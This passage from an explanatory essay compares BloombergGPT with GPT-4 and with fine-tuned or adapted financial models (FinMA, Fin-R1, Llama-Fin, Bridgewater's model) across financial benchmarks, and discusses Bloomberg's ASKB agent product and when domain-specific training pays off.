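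Xie and colleagues' model, FinMA, offers some support for this explanation. They took the smallest version of Meta's Llama, with 7 billion parameters and no special financial pretraining, and fine-tuned it on instructions and answers from six financial datasets. FinMA scored 86 on PhraseBank. Its training included other PhraseBank sentences with their labels, which gave it a large advantage over BloombergGPT, but its score still suggests that a model can learn this task without pretraining on hundreds of billions of tokens of financial text.

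GPT-4's general strength or possible exposure to the labels could also explain the result. Its remaining errors may come more from the labels than from the model, since it scored 97 on the sentences where every annotator agreed. The most useful experiment would be to instruction-tune BloombergGPT and test it again, which only Bloomberg could do.

### Bloomberg's internal tests

The twelve internal tests are the largest gap in the comparison. They include the stock ticker test, whose results are the best evidence that Bloomberg's financial data helped. GPT-4 might have done well on that test anyway, since OPT came fairly close to BloombergGPT without special financial training.

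On the internal sentiment tests, BloombergGPT's average was barely above the "neutral" baseline, so a better model could have scored much higher. The public results aren't enough to determine which model would have won. Xie and colleagues' table doesn't help, because they also copied BloombergGPT's scores from the original paper and built new test sets to resemble Bloomberg's.

### Where smaller models beat GPT-4

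Li and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with much smaller models fine-tuned for each task. These models did better than GPT-4 on three of the eight datasets and came within about two points of it on three more.

| Test | GPT-4 (best) | Smaller specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | 86.00 | 95.36 (BERT) |
| Entity recognition | 56.71 | 82.70 (CRF) |
| Relation extraction | 46.87 | 56.30 (Luke) |
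| Financial PhraseBank | 86 | 84 (FinBERT) |
| FiQA | 88.11 | 87.09 (RoBERTa) |
| Tweets about stocks | 72.12 | 71.96 (RoBERTa) |

Relation extraction means identifying how two things in a sentence are connected, such as a person and the company that employs them. The dataset comes from US company filings and has 22 possible relations, so a model has to tell some similar relations apart.

The CRF's entity recognition score depended heavily on its training data. A CRF, or conditional random field, is an older statistical method that labels the words in a sentence while taking neighbouring labels into account. It scored 82.70 after training on financial agreements very similar to the ones in the test. When Li and colleagues trained it on a general dataset instead, it scored 17.20, less than half of GPT-4's score without any examples. A company can therefore get excellent results from a cheap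 model if it has labelled documents like the ones it wants to process, but the model may be almost useless on anything else.

Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern with FinMA. Its versions scored 97 or 98 on Headline, well above GPT-4, but between 20 and 40 on ConvFinQA, below even BloombergGPT. The researchers attributed the low ConvFinQA scores to the weak mathematical ability of the underlying Llama models. *Large Language Model Adaptation for Financial Sentiment Analysis* (2024) cites FinMA's better scores on several tasks and describes BloombergGPT's results as far from those of other models, some much smaller. That is true of sentiment and headlines, where FinMA had trained on labelled examples from the same datasets, but not of financial calculation.

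GPT-4 also had its clearest advantage over specialised models in calculation. It beat FinQANet, a system trained for this kind of question, on both FinQA and ConvFinQA. (Li and colleagues seem to have swapped FinQANet's scores on the two tests, 68.90 and 61.24, since ConvFinQA's creators reported 69% for their dataset. GPT-4 scored higher in either case.) On FinQA questions that needed more than two steps, even ChatGPT got 32% right, compared with 23% for FinQANet. Finance professionals did considerably better than any of the models, answering about 90% of the questions correctly on both tests.

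## Is it worth training a model for one field?

No Bloomberg product uses BloombergGPT today, and the case for pretraining a model for one field now looks weak for most companies. Fine-tuning an existing model can still be worthwhile, mainly for narrow tasks where a company has its own good labelled examples.

### What happened to BloombergGPT

When Bloomberg announced the model in 2023, Gideon Mann said that it would mostly work "behind the scenes", improving existing Terminal functions. Institutional Investor's *The Bloomberg Terminal Just Got a ChatGPT-Style Upgrade* reported that Bloomberg was integrating the model into the Terminal and was already using the model to produce "silver data", machine-made examples for training smaller models.

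In April 2026, Wayne Barlow, Bloomberg's global head of Terminal products, told A-Team Insight in an interview for *Inside Bloomberg’s ASKB Roadmap* that BloombergGPT was a research model and "is actually not used at all in any of ...". Those products combine commercial models, open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) and small models that Bloomberg builds itself.

Both men can be right, because Mann was largely describing plans and Barlow was describing the products of 2026. A large model can also help build a product without running inside it. For example, BloombergGPT could label many news stories by sentiment, and engineers could train a small model on those labels. Only the small model would go into the Terminal, where it would answer faster, cost less and keep working after Bloomberg retired the large one. It is unclear whether any small model now in use began this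 way, or whether BloombergGPT itself ever ran in a product.

### How ASKB works

Bloomberg's main AI product is now ASKB, a conversational interface to the Terminal. The company opened a test version in February 2026 and made ASKB generally available on 15 October, according to its press release *Die nächste Evolutionsstufe von ASKB* (2026).

When a user asks ASKB a question, several AI agents work on it in parallel. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps, such as running a search. The agents search Bloomberg's company documents, news and research. This material includes hundreds of millions of company documents and research from more than 800 providers, according to Bloomberg's announcement, reprinted as Markets Media's *Bloomberg Introduces Agentic AI to the Terminal* (2026). ASKB combines what the agents find into an answer with links to the sources.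 If the answer includes data analysis, ASKB also shows the code in Bloomberg Query Language (BQL), which the user can inspect or rerun in Excel. Bloomberg had demonstrated BloombergGPT writing simple BQL queries in 2023.

Barlow said that Bloomberg can check whether a number in a summary came from the cited source, down to the individual bullet point. Nihill reported in *Inside the Bloomberg Terminal's AI* (2025) that Bloomberg's AI tools also use entailment checks, which test whether a source supports a statement. A number check should catch an invented figure, but it would be less likely to catch a real figure for the wrong year or a query for the wrong measure of profit, so users still need to look at the sources and the code.

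Bloomberg publishes no accuracy scores for ASKB. Barlow said the company tests each new model against internal targets, but it doesn't publish the targets or the results. Bloomberg does publish the past accuracy of some of the data ASKB uses, such as estimates of company sales from card payments. The missing scores matter to buyers. In a Bloomberg poll of more than 100 senior decision-makers at British financial firms, half named invented facts and numerical errors as their main barrier to adopting AI.

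Two other releases fit the same strategy of connecting models to Bloomberg's data and tools. In late September, Bloomberg launched a service that connects clients' own AI applications to its data (Bloomberg, 2026). A month later, it added an AI coding assistant to BQuant, its data analysis software (Bloomberg, 2026).

### Four views on how to use a company's data

BloombergGPT became a standard example in a wider argument about what companies should do with their data. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, used it in a LinkedIn post to argue that general models beat specialized ones. He pointed out that GPT-4, without special training, had outperformed BloombergGPT on almost all finance tasks, and said this was part of a pattern. He concluded that a company's private data "may be less useful than you think".

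The best reason to accept this view is that much financial work depends on general skills. A model that gets better at reading tables and doing arithmetic also gets better at finance, and GPT-4's 33-point lead on ConvFinQA fits that explanation. But the comparison with GPT-4 is a poor test of Mollick's conclusion about the value of private data because, as a commenter under his post noticed, Bloomberg's own writing was less than 1% of the training text.

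In 2023, Wu and colleagues at Bloomberg credited BloombergGPT's results mainly to the financial text in its training data. Pretraining on such text plausibly helps, because a few examples in a prompt can show a model what a task looks like but can't teach it thousands of stock tickers or the language of company filings. A model that has learned these things can also use them in tasks that have no labelled examples. But Bloomberg never compared BloombergGPT with a matching model trained only on general text.

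Liu and colleagues, who built the open-source FinGPT, argued for adapting an existing model because financial information goes out of date quickly, and a company that trained its own from scratch would have to keep retraining it at great expense. They estimated that adapting a model could cost as little as $262, compared with $2.67 million for training BloombergGPT.

Their method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, is cheap because it leaves the original parameters alone. Most of a model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. For each matrix *W* that it adapts, LoRA learns a correction, the product of two much thinner matrices:

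new *W* = old *W* + *B* × *A*.

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, the correction needs only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The price comparison with BloombergGPT leaves out what someone else has already paid to pretrain the original model, but that expense doesn't matter to a company that can download the model for free.

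A company that adapts an existing model also has to train again whenever it wants to move to a better one, because, as *ASDA* (2026) points out, expertise gained by fine-tuning is tied to one model. Retraining is less of a problem when it is cheap and the company has kept its training examples. Many fine-tuning methods also don't work with commercial models that customers can reach only by sending prompts.

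ASKB reflects a fourth view, that private data is more useful when a general model looks it up than when developers train it into the parameters. A search can find a filing published that morning, which would be missing from a model's training text, and the answer can link to it. Bloomberg can also limit a bank's searches to the research the bank has paid for, whereas training mixes all the sources in the same parameters. And Bloomberg can replace the underlying model without rebuilding its data.

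A-Team Insight interprets ASKB as a bet that Bloomberg's lasting advantage lies in its data, the links between companies and other entities in that data, the software that coordinates the models, and its place in clients' daily work. This is persuasive for questions that depend on facts. But a model can find a document without being able to judge whether an investor should care about it, and that judgement may be easier to teach through training.

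### Why general models could catch up

General models were trained with much more computation. Bloomberg's final training run took about 2.4 × 10²³ operations, including those repeated to save memory. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4's training took about 2.1 × 10²⁵, roughly 90 times as many. The estimate is rough because OpenAI disclosed neither the model's size nor the amount of training text, but even if it is three times too high, GPT-4's training took about 30 times as many operations as Bloomberg's.

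GPT-4 was trained with so much more computation than BloombergGPT that even a small share of it can exceed what BloombergGPT's training used on financial text. The financial half of BloombergGPT's training text accounts for about 1.2 × 10²³ operations. If only 1% of GPT-4's training text was financial (the real share is unknown), OpenAI would have used 2.1 × 10²³ operations on it.

Most of FinPile came from web pages and public filings, so OpenAI and other developers could also get plenty of financial text. Bloomberg's selection and cleaning probably still helped, though a competitor with enough money could do much of that work too. Instruction tuning probably gave general models a smaller advantage, because GPT-4 was far ahead of BloombergGPT even before instruction tuning.

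### How well do adapted models do?

These disadvantages apply mainly to a company that trains a model from scratch. A company that adapts an existing model benefits from the computing already done to train it, but studies from 2025 and 2026 show that even improving on the original model is harder than one might expect.

One of the more successful examples is the small reasoning model that Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe in *Fin-R1*. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model with 7 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on about 60,000 financial questions with worked answers, which they had generated with the much larger DeepSeek-R1 and then filtered. They then used reinforcement learning. The model wrote several answers to each question, and each answer earned one point for following the required layout and one for being correct. The training made answers that scored above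 the group's average more likely.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B (starting model) | Fin-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | 60.0 | 76.0 | 71.0 |
| ConvFinQA | 66.0 | 85.0 | 82.0 |
| Ant-Finance | 85.0 | 81.0 | 90.0 |
| Sentiment of financial tweets | 68.0 | 71.0 | 78.0 |
| Finance-Instruct | 49.0 | 62.9 | 70.0 |
| Average | 65.6 | 75.2 | 78.2 |

A gain of almost ten points is large, especially for a model with about a hundredth of DeepSeek-R1's parameters. The biggest improvements were in calculation, though the score on Ant-Finance fell. But Fin-R1's developers took their training questions partly from existing benchmarks, so some of the gain may come from training on similar questions. They also didn't compare Fin-R1 with the leading commercial models.

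A later test gave the opposite result. *FinChain* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) used 290 templates for financial problems, such as compound interest, and filled each with ten different sets of numbers to make 2,900 new problems that no model could have memorised. Fin-R1 got the final answer right 53% of the time, while the model it was trained from got 65%. GPT-4.1 reached 85% and GPT-5 82%.

The test may have been unfair to Fin-R1 because it generally limited answers to 4,096 tokens, and models that reason at length may have run out of space. DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons at length, scored 29%, while DeepSeek's V3.1 model scored 84%. Another finance model, Fin-o1, scored 53%, compared with 32% and 33% for two general models of the same size. Fin-R1's earlier gains clearly did not carry over to this different kind of test, but the results don't establish that financial training made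 it worse.

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at finance. In *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning*, Hayrapetyan, Kalmykov and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned general models on financial questions and tested them on material that included technical analysis, derivatives trading and exam questions for investment professionals. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 3.2 to 4.0 points. The researchers attribute the drop to forgetting, in which a model loses financial abilities it already had as it adjusts to a narrow set of examples.

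They got better results by keeping the new model close to the old one. A frozen copy of the starting model acted as a teacher, and the training minimised a weighted sum:

loss = 0.8 × (difference from the teacher's predictions) + 0.2 × (error on the new examples).

This raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.8 points over the starting models. Averaging the parameters of a fine-tuned model and its starting model also raised accuracy, by 0.9 points. A company could easily gain as much by waiting for the next general model.

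Other adapted models have beaten commercial ones by wide margins on familiar tasks. *Demystifying Domain-adaptive Post-training for Financial LLMs* (Ke, Ming and colleagues, 2025) presents the method used to produce Llama-Fin, a model with 8 billion parameters. In the slides *Domain-adaptive Post-training For Financial LLMs*, Ke highlights its scores against GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. Llama-Fin led by 91 to 82 on Financial PhraseBank and 77 to 43 on entity recognition, but only by 54 to 51 on FinanceBench, a test of open questions about finance.

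Part of the difference may come from the prompts. GPT-4o scored 69 on FiQA in this comparison, while the older GPT-4 scored 88 in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* The pattern is still similar to that of 2023, when small fine-tuned models did best on tasks with fixed labels and had a much smaller advantage on open questions.

### When special training pays

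The best recent case for specialized training comes from Bridgewater, a hedge fund, which wanted a model to pick out the documents its investors should read. The task depends on the firm's own preferences. For example, an article about a small company's stock market listing is financial news, but it rarely matters to an investor who studies whole economies.

In June 2026, Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* tested models on six such tasks. With simple prompts, leading general models matched the judgments of the firm's investors only about half the time. Detailed instructions from experts raised this to around 75%, and the best general model reached 78.2%. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* identifies that model as GPT 5.5. Bridgewater then fine-tuned Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, which reached 84.7% at less than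 a thirteenth of the running cost per task.

The quality of the labels was crucial. Bridgewater first bought labels from non-experts, but many were wrong, so models trained on them did badly. Checking every label would have taken too much of its experts' time, so the team trained a model on the flawed labels, used it to relabel the same documents, and sent the experts only the cases where the two labels differed. Bridgewater's most valuable private data was its investors' judgement about documents, many of which other firms could also read. FinPile, which had no labels, was a different kind of asset.

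The size of the advantage is uncertain. The figures come from an internal evaluation, as The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* notes. Bridgewater's partner, Thinking Machines Lab, supplied the training service and so has an interest in the result. Stronger general models have appeared since. Improving the prompts added about 25 points, far more than the fine-tuned model's final lead of 6.5, so a company should try that before training a model.

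An outside test supports the claim that this kind of judgement is difficult for general models. For *Frontier Financial Judgement*, Harris (2026) worked with professional analysts on 656 items that test whether an AI agent can recognise news likely to move a share price. The best agent matched all the expert labels in only 52.4% of cases. The rate of false alarms, which matters for a tool meant to save reading time, ranged from about 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

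A specialized model that is no more accurate than a general one can still be worth training if it costs less to run and processes enough documents. Suppose that labeling and training cost $200,000 and a general model costs one cent per document. At Bridgewater's cost ratio, the specialized model saves about 0.93 cents per document, so it recovers its cost after about 22 million documents. That volume is plausible for a company like Bloomberg, whose Terminal adds over a million news stories a day, but not for a small investment firm.

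Speed and privacy can also matter. Barlow gave speed as one reason Bloomberg uses small models for some steps in ASKB. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids sending confidential documents to a supplier. Klinger, writing about international development, also cites government rules on where data may go and languages that are rare in general training text. Several of these are reasons to run a small or private model, but an existing one may be good enough without further training.

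### Financial research by AI agents

In more recent tests, a model has to do research using search tools, which is closer to what ASKB does. *Thomson* (2026) describes a question from one of them, Finance Agent v2, about whether Centene, an American health insurer, owed its policyholders a rebate in 2020 or 2025, and in which year it came closer to owing one. Answering it requires finding the right figures in two annual reports and knowing the rule that makes insurers pay rebates when they spend too little of their premiums on care. Pretraining on financial text might help with the rule, but the figures have to come from the reports.

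*FrontierFinance* (Zhang, August 2026) tested AI systems on 220 research questions written by experts, with more than 11,000 grading criteria. A system built by Samaya AI came first with 56.0%. Claude Fable 5, the best general model, scored 49.2% and cost about twice as much to run. Samaya's lead is evidence that specialising can help, but it should be treated with caution because the company designed the test. It also isn't clear that a specially trained model explains the lead, because Zhang found that the tools around a model strongly affected both quality and cost.

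The open-weight Kimi K3 scored 46.4%, less than three points behind Claude Fable 5, at under a quarter of the cost. This further weakens the case for pretraining a financial model from scratch. A company can now download a model nearly as good at financial research as the best commercial one and spend its money on tools, data and expert labels instead.
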